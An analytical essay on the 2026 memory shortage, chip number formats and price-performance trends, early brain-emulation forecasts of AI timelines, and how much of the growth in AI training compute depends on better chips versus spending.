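IDC expects PC shipments in 2027 to be the lowest since 2005 and the average PC to cost $1,331, 15.7% more than in 2026, according to IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026). The 2025 figures for average price and PC shipments are calculated from IDC's percentage changes for 2026.

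Average phone prices overstate the increase for any one model, because cheap phones make up a shrinking share of sales. In IDC's figures, shipments of phones under $200 fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, while shipments of all other phones rise slightly, from 737 million to 773 million. Some of those will be former budget phones that now cost more than $200. IDC assumes the big brands will raise their prices by 10 to 30%.

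Some buyers will get worse hardware for their money. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint found manufacturers had cut the memory in some phones, so a phone can cost the same as before and have less memory. There is less evidence of delayed products. Kundu's *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch* (2026) mentions reports that Sony was considering delaying its next PlayStation until 2028 or 2029.

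IDC lowered its phone shipment forecasts with every revision, which suggests that it repeatedly underestimated the shortage. In November 2025, it expected shipments to fall by between 0.9% and 5.2% in 2026. By February, it expected a 12.9% drop in 2026, followed by 2% growth in 2027 (Lamba, 2026, *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge*). It changed the 2027 forecast to a 1.1% decline in May, and to a 12.6% decline by December. Counterpoint forecasts a 6% decline for 2027.

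Memory seems to be the main cause, though IDC (2026) also blames extra costs from the US-Iran war. Some phone makers cannot get enough memory at any price. Savov (2026), in *Smartphone market to shrink 13% due to memory chip crisis, says IDC*, quotes Cristiano Amon, chief executive of Qualcomm, which sells more mobile processors than any other company. He said that the problem was availability as well as price, and that memory supply would determine the size of the phone market.

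Thompson and Spanuth predicted that slow-lane users would fall behind because their purchases no longer paid for better chips. In 2026, consumers instead lost access to a part that manufacturers already knew how to make, because AI companies would pay more for it. New factories can fix that, though slowly. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028.

SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, expects the shortage to last until the end of 2030. CNA's *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029* (2026) reports that the company's board has approved about $38 billion of investment through 2031. SK Hynix benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because this makes them more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. But IDC, which has no such interest, also expects manufacturers to offer their new capacity to AI customers first.

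### What counts as a faster chip?

Chip designers who work for AI customers improve the kinds of arithmetic that AI uses. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, but neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding because each output combines many small calculations. Shorter numbers take less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip of a given size can process more of them.

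Nvidia's specifications for the H100, which it launched in 2022, and for Rubin, which began to sell in volume in 2026, show how much the choice of format matters:

| Number format | H100, trillion FLOP/s | Rubin, trillion FLOP/s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34 | 33 | none |
| 32-bit | 67 | 130 | 1.9-fold |
| 16-bit | 989 | 4,000 | 4-fold |
| Fastest format | 1,979 (8-bit) | 50,000 (4-bit) | 25-fold |

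Rubin is 25 times as fast when each chip is measured at its highest speed, and four times as fast when both use 16-bit precision. The remaining factor of about six comes from the change of format and from circuits designed for 4-bit numbers. Over four years, a 25-fold increase is growth of 124% a year, while a fourfold increase is 41% a year.

Even the fourfold gain in 16-bit speed comes from a larger product. Rubin has 4.2 times the H100's 80 billion transistors, on two large pieces of silicon instead of one, so 16-bit speed per transistor did not improve. Rubin may still be better value, depending on what its transistors cost.

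Epoch AI multiplies speed by the number of bits, which removes only part of the effect of number format. On that measure, Rubin's 4-bit speed is about 13 times the H100's 8-bit speed, because Nvidia has devoted so much of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic. When both chips use 16-bit numbers, Rubin is still four times as fast.

The faster number formats can help AI developers. They would get the full benefit if a model trained with 4-bit numbers learned as much from each operation as one trained with 16-bit numbers, but some steps usually need more precision, so the benefit is smaller. These gains will also run out, because a number can't be shorter than one bit. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible.

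Users who need 64-bit arithmetic, which many physical simulations use, get much less from the new chips. This arithmetic is slightly slower on Rubin than on the H100. The H100 also has special circuits for 64-bit matrix calculations that run at up to 67 trillion FLOP/s. For certain calculations, software can recover some of the lost speed by combining many lower-precision operations into a 64-bit result.

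Nvidia also advertises measures of performance that cover more than the chip. In its results for the quarter to October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported that Blackwell processed ten times as much per megawatt as the previous generation on a benchmark of running AI models. That matters a lot to a data centre with a limited power supply. But the gain can reflect better software, networking and number formats as well as better chips, so forecasters should not treat it as tenfold growth in FLOP/s.

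### If AI spending fell

Much of the AI money comes from a small group of companies. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings* reports that investors are asking whether such companies can earn adequate returns on their spending. If they cut their budgets, chipmakers would have to find other customers for the next process node.

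TSMC could probably still afford to develop a new manufacturing process. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, it would still take in about $123 billion a year if it lost half of its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI. That is about 20 times its average annual research spending over the five years to 2025. The factories would be harder to justify, because TSMC would need enough orders to fill them.

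Phone buyers might provide some of those orders. In early 2019, phone chips were earning TSMC $13 billion a year, and a next-generation factory cost roughly $7 billion by the industry estimate that Thompson and Spanuth use. Phone chips now earn it about $39 billion a year, and a 2-nanometre factory costs about $28 billion. A year of phone revenue would therefore pay for about 1.4 factories, down from about 1.9. The comparison is rough because the two factories may differ in capacity, but it suggests that phones could still support a new node, with fewer factories and probably a longer wait between nodes.

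The fall in phone sales would do less damage than its size suggests, because nearly all of the lost sales are of cheap phones, which seldom use the newest chips. IDC expects iPhone shipments, which are important for TSMC's leading nodes, to fall by only 2.8% in 2027.

A cut in AI spending would take years to affect which nodes are available. TSMC is already building capacity for A14, and nodes take so long to develop that a cut in 2027 would mainly threaten those due in the 2030s. Before that, TSMC would probably build fewer factories for its existing nodes.

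Long-term contracts would also soften the immediate impact on suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity by October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier. About $203 billion of that falls in the financial year that begins in early 2027. The contracts move much of the risk from the suppliers to Nvidia. But $390 billion is about six quarters of Nvidia's profit at the latest quarter's rate, so Nvidia might try to renegotiate if its customers stopped buying.

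In Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, argues that the memory industry has become less vulnerable to slumps because more of its products are customised, so manufacturers work closely with customers and know more about future demand. He expects any slowdown to be gradual. In a slump, though, a manufacturer may have no other buyer for memory designed to fit one company's accelerator, whereas it can sell ordinary DRAM to any phone maker.

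Software could make it harder for a new technology to revive the industry. Thompson and Spanuth point out that when nearly everyone used compatible general-purpose processors, the inventor of a replacement for silicon chips could expect a large market, because existing programs would run on it. Developers who have already rewritten their programs for particular accelerators would have to rewrite them again to use the replacement. Fewer would switch, so investors would have less reason to fund it.

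Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC's analysts expect an AI downturn to bring little relief for PC buyers. Many memory contracts run until 2030 or 2031, so much of the output would still belong to AI companies unless they gave up or resold their share. Consumers might eventually benefit, since the memory factories would still exist and could make more chips for phones and PCs.

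## How did early AI forecasts allow for a hardware slowdown?

Between 2008 and 2014, several forecasters tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when computers could run a copy of a human brain. Nobody could measure how far AI research was from success, but forecasters could estimate how much computing a whole brain emulation would take and how quickly computers were improving. Their forecasts therefore depended on how long that improvement would last. Some compared a fast trend with a slow one, while others let users enter their own expectations, described scenarios or simulated thousands of possible futures. Their dates range from 2019 to after 2100, and much of that spread comes from how they treated hardware.

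### A fast trend and a slow one

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computing requirement by multiplying the number of parts to simulate, the FLOP needed to update each part, and the number of updates per second. The result depends on how much detail the simulation needs. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, experts at the workshop behind the report considered three levels of detail most plausible. The simplest treats each neuron as a unit that sends pulses to other neurons. The next, electrophysiology, divides neurons into many electrically active compartments. The third, the metabolome, also tracks about 100 chemicals in each compartment, for a total of 10¹⁸ quantities. At 1,000 FLOP per update and 10,000 updates a second, this level requires 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

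They then calculated when $1 million would buy that much speed if computing power per dollar kept growing at a constant rate. They had two candidates for that rate, because retail computers were improving tenfold every 6.4 years and supercomputers tenfold every 3.7 years.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s needed | Retail trend | Supercomputer trend, as published | Supercomputer trend, recalculated for $1 million |
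|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The last column corrects what looks like a mistake in the supercomputer trend, whose published dates match a budget of $100 million instead of $1 million. The trend starts from Roadrunner, a machine that reached about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million, so a dollar bought roughly 10 million FLOP/s. To get 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for $1 million, a dollar has to buy 100,000 times as much, which takes about 18 years at the trend's rate. The correction removes about seven years of the gap between the two trends, but 16 to 35 years remain.

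Neither trend includes a slowdown, although Sandberg and Bostrom expected exponential growth to break at some point and cited a study which found that heat would become the main problem after 10 to 20 years. The retail trend was their cautious case, partly because the makers of ordinary computers were not all aiming for maximum performance, or even for maximum performance per dollar.

Their own data included a slow period that buyers may have caused. In the 1970s and 1980s, MIPS per dollar took about 8.7 years to grow tenfold. They suggested, without offering evidence, that this was because manufacturers were selling cheap home computers with weaker processors. If that slow rate had returned permanently in 2007, their retail formula would put the electrophysiology level in 2102 instead of 2068. At the fastest rate they found, tenfold every 3.5 years, the date would be 2045.

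Grace (2015) updated the calculation with newer prices and estimated that an emulation at the three levels would cost about $100,000, $1 billion or $1 trillion an hour to run. She assumed that prices would fall tenfold every four years and that an emulation would become competitive at $100 an hour, which gave dates of 2027, 2043 and 2055. She considered these broadly in line with the roadmap. A new measurement of the price trend could move such dates by decades. At the slower rate that AI Impacts measured for cheap GPUs in 2017, the wait for the simplest emulation would be 30 to 48 years instead of 12.

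### Asking users how long growth would last

The Uncertain Future was a web application that let people build their own forecast. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed most of it in the summer of 2008. Users entered separate probability distributions for how long hardware growth would continue, how much computing a brain model would need, and how likely a nuclear war or other major disruption was, and the program combined them (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009, *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*). Rayhawk and colleagues wanted to discourage people from settling on one vivid story about the future. For many users, the scenario they thought most likely had less than half of the probability.

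The hardware question was about when growth would level off if no disaster, human-level AI or major enhancement of human intelligence came first. Its help text listed four views, three of them with a button that loaded a matching distribution:

| View | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Cost of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon Moore (2005): fundamental limits in 10 to 20 years | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 | $21 billion |
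| Pat Gelsinger of Intel (2008): growth continues through 2029 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 12.7 | $39 million |
| Ray Kurzweil (2001): new technologies sustain growth for at least a century | 14.5 | 16.1 | 17.7 | $1,600 |
| Ilkka Tuomi (2002): consumer demand will run out | none | none | none | – |

The help text gives no units, but the numbers are probably powers of ten for the FLOP/s that a dollar buys once growth has levelled off. The costs in the last column depend on that reading. The figure of 2 × 10¹⁹ comes from Bostrom's estimate, which the site offered for simulating a brain in detail. Under Moore's median ceiling, only a government or a very large company could ever afford the hardware, while under Kurzweil's it would cost about as much as a laptop.

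Tuomi's view is closest to the hypothesis that buyers could cause stagnation. According to the site's summary, he thinks that developing faster chips requires large consumer demand, which will be missing in future, so hardware will slowly level off at a limit set by demand. The summary doesn't mention mobile devices. Tuomi had argued that demand played only a limited role in the industry's earlier growth, so he was predicting a change in what drives progress.

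Tuomi's view was also the only one without a button that loaded a ready-made distribution. The developers may have had nothing to convert into one, since the summary of his view includes neither a date nor a level for the limit. Users who agreed with him could still draw a distribution by hand, but without a starting point. That probably mattered, because the developers warn in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* that people who adjust a default usually adjust it too little. They also advise users to widen their distributions, since most people are overconfident. The buttons worked against that advice, because each loaded a range of only two or three powers of ten, while the medians for Moore and Kurzweil are seven powers of ten apart.

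The site also mixed up two trends. The developers define Moore's law as a doubling of transistor counts, but most of the listed views are about computing power per dollar. Moore himself was talking about transistors approaching the size of atoms, and the developers treated this as a limit on computing power per dollar. One of these trends can stop while the other continues, as the stall in clock speeds after 2004 showed.

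### Naik's scenarios

In July 2014, Naik, whose argument about fading demand appears earlier, wrote a companion piece on what might happen over the next 10 to 15 years. He took it as settled that the familiar form of hardware progress was ending. Transistors could keep shrinking for about a decade, but he thought that the cost per transistor had probably stopped falling at 28 nanometres. What he considered uncertain was whether new technology would replace the old kind of progress, whether buyers would still want more computing power, and how software would respond. He described three outcomes:

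- **Ordinary growth.** Computing improves as other advanced industries do, with a doubling time of 10 to 25 years. That is 2.8 to 7.2% a year, or tenfold every 33 to 83 years. A new product as important as the smartphone appears about once a generation instead of every few years.
- **Continued fast growth.** The signs of a slowdown turn out to be misleading, and computing keeps doubling in less than five years.
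- **A new kind of computer.** Quantum computing or something similar becomes practical, but people have to rewrite much of the world's software to use it. Naik thought this unlikely.

He expected better algorithms and parallel computing to become more important in all three. He thought consumers were close to having enough computing power, so growth in demand would have to come from companies analysing very large datasets. A commenter replied that virtual reality might revive consumer demand. By contrast, the consulting firm McKinsey had expected fewer markets to need leading-edge chips, but strong growth in those that remained, such as mobile applications, which it thought would help sustain Moore's law.

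Naik attached no probabilities to his scenarios, so nobody could use them to calculate a date. He came closest to giving a probability in the comments, when a critic called his view of Moore's law far too pessimistic and Naik offered a bet at odds of between 2:1 and 4:1 in his own favour. He could expect to profit if the chance of a slowdown was above 33% at 2:1, or above 20% at 4:1, so he may not have thought a slowdown more likely than not.

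Two of Naik's scenarios then happened at once. At the average rate Coyle and Hampton found for the years after 2015, CPU performance per dollar would take about 23 years to double. GPUs needed less than four years to double, and AI accelerators have since needed less than two. Naik had written that reality usually combines features of several scenarios, but his scenarios treated computing as a single technology. A forecaster who picked the right one for PCs would therefore have been badly wrong about AI.

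### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built the possibility of a slowdown into the calculation itself. A Monte Carlo model replaces uncertain inputs with random draws and repeats the calculation many times. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each of which works as follows:

1. He draws a level of detail, centred on electrophysiology, and converts it into a computing requirement.
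2. He draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. He takes a historical dataset of computing power per dollar and resamples it. If the dataset has 100 machines, he draws 100 times at random, so that some machines appear twice and others not at all.
4. He fits an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of the resampled data, so the ceiling differs from one scenario to the next.
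5. Hardware is ready in the first year when computing power per dollar times the budget reaches the requirement.
6. He draws a year within the next 30 for the start of serious research, and adds random delays for learning to scan a brain (typically about a decade) and to turn the scan into a working model (much more uncertain).
7. The emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

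For example, suppose a scenario requires 10²² operations per second and has a budget of $100 million. Each dollar then has to buy 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 100 million MIPS. If scanning is ready in 2038, neuroscience is ready in 2047, and the fitted curve reaches that level in 2055, then the emulation arrives in 2055 and hardware is the bottleneck. If the curve instead levels off at 10 million MIPS per dollar, the emulation never arrives.

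Sandberg first used Nordhaus's data. In version 1.2, he switched to Koh and Magee's and added a third variant, in which computing power per dollar grows exponentially without a ceiling.

| Data and curve | Middle half of arrival dates | Median arrival date | Scenarios that never get enough hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, S-curve | 2047–2074 | 2059 | 51% |
| Koh and Magee, S-curve | 2053–2080 | 2064 | 20% |
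| Koh and Magee, exponential | 2101–2129 | 2115 | none |

The arrival dates cover only the scenarios in which an emulation arrives. Nordhaus's data produce an earlier median than Koh and Magee's, even though they make emulation much less likely overall. This is because scenarios with low hardware ceilings drop out, and those that remain tend to have fast hardware growth. Across all scenarios, the chance of an emulation by each dataset's own median date is about 25% with Nordhaus's data and 40% with Koh and Magee's. The median across all scenarios is in the early 2070s for Koh and Magee's data. Nordhaus's data have no such median, because more than half of the scenarios never produce an emulation.

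The two datasets agree more closely on how often hardware is the obstacle. Hardware arrives last in 56% of scenarios with Koh and Magee's data and 32% with Nordhaus's. These shares must refer only to successful scenarios, since failures for lack of hardware alone make up 51% of all scenarios with Nordhaus's data. Including those failures, hardware either arrives last or is never good enough in about 65% of all scenarios with Koh and Magee's data and 67% with Nordhaus's.

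Hardware also affects how much warning people would get before human brains can be emulated. When hardware is the bottleneck, researchers can emulate small brains long before human ones. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a mouse brain needs about a thousandth of the computing power, so it would come 11 years earlier than human emulation on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the retail trend. If price-performance rose tenfold every 16 years, the gap would be 48 years. When neuroscience is the bottleneck, a breakthrough can come suddenly, when computers are already cheap enough to run enormous numbers of copies.

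Sandberg left out the cost of electricity. Including it could have made hardware matter more. In most scenarios, an emulation uses far more power than a biological brain, and in some it uses more than the world generates. From about 2050, a growing number of scenarios need more computation per joule than physics allows for ordinary computing, in which each operation erases information.

### Old data cannot reveal the ceiling

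Sandberg's ceilings come from data on a trend that had not yet levelled off, and such data contain almost no information about where it will. The table compares two hypothetical logistic curves. Both start at 1 and at first grow tenfold every five years, but one levels off at a million and the other at a billion.

| Year | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.99 | 100.00 |
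| 20 | 9,901 | 10,000 |
| 25 | 90,909 | 99,990 |
| 30 | 500,000 | 999,001 |
| 40 | 990,099 | 90.9 million |
| 60 | 1 million | 999 million |

After 20 years the curves differ by 1%, although one ceiling is a thousand times as high as the other. Real data are far too noisy to show such a difference. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that supercomputers available at the same time differed in performance per dollar by at least a factor of ten. Even in year 30, when the lower curve is halfway to its ceiling, the curves differ only twofold. A forecaster could confidently tell them apart only several years later, when the slowdown would already be obvious.

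Curve-fitting software will still produce a ceiling, but its height depends on small chance variations in the data. In Sandberg's results, the 90% range for computing power in 2100 runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS per dollar, a span of 37 orders of magnitude. The top of the range is not physically credible. Sandberg cites an estimate that a computer using single atoms as bits could do up to 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. A dollar would have to buy about three billion tonnes of that computer to reach the top figure.

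The share of scenarios that fail is 20% with one dataset and 51% with the other. The datasets share much of their data, so with results this different, neither figure is a reliable estimate of the chance of permanent failure. Sandberg himself warned against treating the 20% as a serious bound on the probability of brain emulation.

The exponential version delays the median arrival by 51 years, even though it has no ceiling. An S-curve can be shallow in early decades, steep in recent ones and flat later, but an exponential has only one growth rate, so Sandberg's fit follows the slower long-term trend and misses the faster growth around 2000. He could have fitted a separate, faster exponential to recent years, but he points out that a modeller who can choose the starting year can get almost any growth rate.

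Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, so the S-curves reflect the fast growth around 2000 but little or none of the CPU slowdown that followed. Sandberg acknowledged that the model needed newer processor data.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, praised the attempt. But he found it very implausible that the cost of computing would approach a permanent floor by about 2040, as it did in the early version, which was based on Nordhaus's data. Hanson accepted that physical quantities have limits and that costs might fall more slowly. But he saw no reason why costs should soon stop falling forever, especially while computing a mind in a machine still cost far more than computing it in a brain. Nobody has optimised brains for cost, so it would be odd if factories could never match them.

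He also objected to the fixed budget, because a permanent limit of $1 billion per project would in effect mean that the economy had stopped growing.

In version 1.2, Sandberg conceded that the assumption of a permanent minimum cost per operation is "not obviously true", because a rich enough civilisation could afford vast resources. He added the exponential version to show what happens without that minimum. But he kept the S-curve for his main results and left the budget range unchanged.

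Hanson is right that "never" is too strong. If budgets grew by 3% a year, a project that missed its target by a factor of ten would succeed after 78 more years, even if price-performance had stopped improving entirely. If price-performance instead slowed to a tenfold improvement every 15 years, the extra wait would be 15 years even without budget growth. For a forecast of the next few decades, though, an 80-year halt matters nearly as much as a permanent one.

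The model doesn't include an ordinary slowdown, in which growth continues at a lower rate. CPU growth since 2005 looks more like this than like either of Sandberg's curves. A modeller could draw the year of the slowdown and the later growth rate at random, just as Sandberg drew the budget. Those numbers would obviously be guesses, whereas readers could mistake a fitted ceiling for a measurement.

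### How the forecasts look in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but this is a weak test of these forecasts, because Sandberg put the chance of success before 2040 at only 2.4%, even assuming that emulation eventually arrives.

The hardware forecasts are easier to check, but the result depends on the number format. The table compares the 2026 predictions from Sandberg and Bostrom's formulas with the peak speed of Nvidia's Rubin, assuming a price of $50,000 per chip.

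| Forecast or chip | Billion FLOP/s per dollar, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Retail trend | 2.3 |
| Supercomputer trend | 750 |
| Rubin, 64-bit | 0.7 |
| Rubin, 32-bit | 2.6 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 80 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1,000 |

The forecasts are in 2007 dollars, and adjusting for inflation would raise the Rubin figures by a little over half. Even then, Rubin's 64-bit speed falls short of the retail trend, which was meant to be the cautious forecast, though its 4-bit speed beats the supercomputer trend. The 64-bit comparison is the fairest, because Sandberg and Bostrom based their conversion to FLOP/s on LINPACK, a benchmark that normally uses 64-bit numbers. It suggests that hardware fell behind the forecasts. Whether that would delay an emulation depends on how much precision the emulation needs, which nobody knows.

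The larger surprise is that AI advanced without anyone copying a brain. The Uncertain Future allowed for this. It included separate questions about "neuromorphic" AI, which copies the brain without anyone having to understand how the copy works, and AI designed from a theory of intelligence. Today's large neural networks fit neither description well. Developers train them on large amounts of data, without copying a particular brain or needing a theory that explains how the finished system works.

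The emulation forecasts estimate the speed, in FLOP/s, needed to run a finished mind. They leave out training because scanning an adult brain would supply what a trained network has to learn. An AI developer also needs enough total computation, in FLOP, to train the model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A computer just fast enough to run the simplest of the three emulations, at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, would take about 16 years to do that much computation, while one just fast enough to run the electrophysiology version would take 14 hours.

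Hardware speed alone was also a poor predictor of when human-level AI would arrive. Carlsmith, in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's capabilities. Since 2022, a single H100 has offered about that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Grace had written that if the world passed brain-level hardware and nothing happened, that would rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important. Carlsmith's estimate is uncertain, and published estimates collected by AI Impacts range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, so the world may not have passed that point. But one fast chip does not produce a capable AI system without the right software and a great deal of training.

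Hanson's complaint about budgets has held up well. Sandberg allowed a project at most $1 billion, which is less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. That revenue comes from many customers, but it shows how much money became available once AI looked profitable. In Sandberg's model, raising a budget a hundredfold has the same effect as improving price-performance a hundredfold, so extra money saves more time when hardware improves slowly. With the larger budget, a project could afford the hardware it needs about 7 years sooner on the 2008 supercomputer trend, and 20 to 32 years sooner at the slower rate that AI Impacts found in 2017.

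## How much of the growth in AI compute depends on better chips?

Better chips account for about a fifth to a quarter of the recent growth in training compute. Most of the rest came from spending, as AI companies used more chips and ran them for longer. If price-performance had stopped improving, training compute would still have grown more than threefold a year. But spending can't grow that quickly for long, and as it slows, growth in compute will depend more on better chips.

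### Dividing up the growth

Analysts compare the logarithms of growth factors to work out how much each factor contributed, because the factors multiply while their logarithms add. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the chip company Broadcom doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was about 21% faster (1.65 × 1.21 ≈ 2). Faster chips therefore accounted for log 1.21 ÷ log 2, or 28%, of the growth, and extra chips accounted for the other 72%.

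The same method works for training compute, which is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Utilisation has changed little, so if price-performance grows by 35% a year, close to the long-run rate for GPUs, spending must be growing 5 ÷ 1.35 = 3.7-fold a year. Better chips then account for log 1.35 ÷ log 5, or 19%, of the growth in training compute. If price-performance grows by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for accelerators since 2023, they account for 25%.

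| | Price-performance grows 35% a year | Price-performance grows 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of growth from better chips | 19% | 25% |
| Yearly growth if price-performance freezes | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Years to a thousandfold increase, on trend | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Same, with price-performance frozen | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Same, with everything else frozen | 23 | 17 |

Cost data support a similar figure. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Training compute is growing 5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43 for price-performance, or 22% of the growth on a log scale.

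The contribution of better chips is slightly higher when growth is broken down in physical units. Epoch AI found that, from 2018, the speed of the chips used for large training runs grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the runs 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips supplied just over a quarter of the growth, extra chips about two fifths and longer runs a third. The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more of the factors.

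The physical breakdown is more useful if developers are short of time rather than money. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* points out that training compute should then follow the peak speed of chips, whatever they cost. Chip speed has grown faster than speed per dollar because chips have become more expensive. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that from the mid-2000s to 2025, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years (62% a year) while launch prices doubled every five years (15% a year). Speed per dollar therefore grew by about 41% a year.

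The same study found that memory size and bandwidth grew by only about 23% a year. If memory keeps falling behind processing speed, chips will spend more time waiting for data. Utilisation would fall, and training compute would grow more slowly than peak speeds suggest.

These calculations assume that spending would continue as before if chips stopped improving, but it might not. Companies would cancel projects that are worth starting only because compute keeps getting cheaper, and might give other projects bigger budgets to make up for the missing improvement. Owners would also keep their chips longer if nothing better came along. Doubling a chip's working life from four years to eight would halve the purchase cost per hour of use, but this one-time gain is smaller than the gain from two years of improvement at 49% a year.

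### What happens when spending slows

The leading AI companies have increased their training compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown. They have done this by training for longer, using a growing share of the world's chips, and devoting a growing share of their own compute to the largest run. None of these trends can continue indefinitely.

Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029). It considers longer runs uneconomic because a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and may finish with a better model. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and better chips would supply 31% of it instead of 25%. Developers could compensate by using more chips. If chips stopped improving, developers would have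 less reason to wait for better ones, so somewhat longer runs would make sense.

The companies' share of the world's chips has more room to grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If two companies with a 20% share kept quadrupling their compute every year while the total kept tripling, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Soon after that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

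Total AI compute is growing more slowly than training compute, and more of its growth comes from better chips. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. Price-performance is improving by 49% a year, so they should be able to buy 1.70 × 1.49 = 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. This matches the growth in chip sales that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. Better chips account for 43% of this growth, roughly twice their share of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI also sees signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

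Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, up 77% on the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Some of that increase pays for more expensive memory rather than more compute. In May, Epoch AI expected total capital expenditure on AI to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and noted that it was already consuming most of the operating profits of the companies leading the buildout.

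Suppose spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and the leading companies already use nearly all AI compute by then. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year while price-performance rises 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year and reach $19 trillion in 2030. If chips stopped improving in 2027, spending would have to reach $64 trillion, more than half of today's world output. Neither level of spending is plausible unless AI makes the whole economy grow far faster, so spending growth will probably slow whether or not chips keep improving.

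The next table shows how much more a halt in price-performance would matter after that. It assumes growth of 49% a year before the halt.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in training compute | Share from better chips | Years to a thousandfold increase | Same, if price-performance stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 5-fold | 25% | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 37% | 6.3 | 10 |
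| 70% | 2.5-fold | 43% | 7.4 | 13 |
| 20% | 79% | 69% | 12 | 38 |
| none | 49% | 100% | 17 | never |

A halt in chip improvement would delay growth in AI compute by 1.4 years if spending keeps growing at its recent rate, but by 26 years if spending grows by 20% a year.

Even with flat spending and no progress in chips, installed compute would keep rising for a few years, because each year's purchases add to the existing stock. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI investment and the economy affect each other, assumes that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete every year. At that rate, if purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year and then level off, the stock grows 2.2-fold in five years and never more than 2.4-fold. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, the stock grows tenfold in five years on the same flat budget.

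CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2022 that the growth of training compute could not last much longer and might already be slowing. It cited the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and congestion between processors when training very large models. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, which is growth of about 5.3-fold a year.

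AI compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the slowdown did not come when CSET expected it. Companies turned out to be willing to spend far more than before. Growth had slowed earlier, when training runs passed about 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that runs above this size were too large for small clusters, so developers had to build large dedicated ones.

It is harder to tell whether growth has slowed since 2025. Leading companies publish little about their training runs, and Epoch AI has limited data on their models after early 2025. The largest training run it knows of is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The fivefold trend is therefore based mostly on older models. CSET's argument about cost could still be right at a much larger scale, since its reasons are similar to those for expecting a slowdown now.

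### Forecasts of a ceiling

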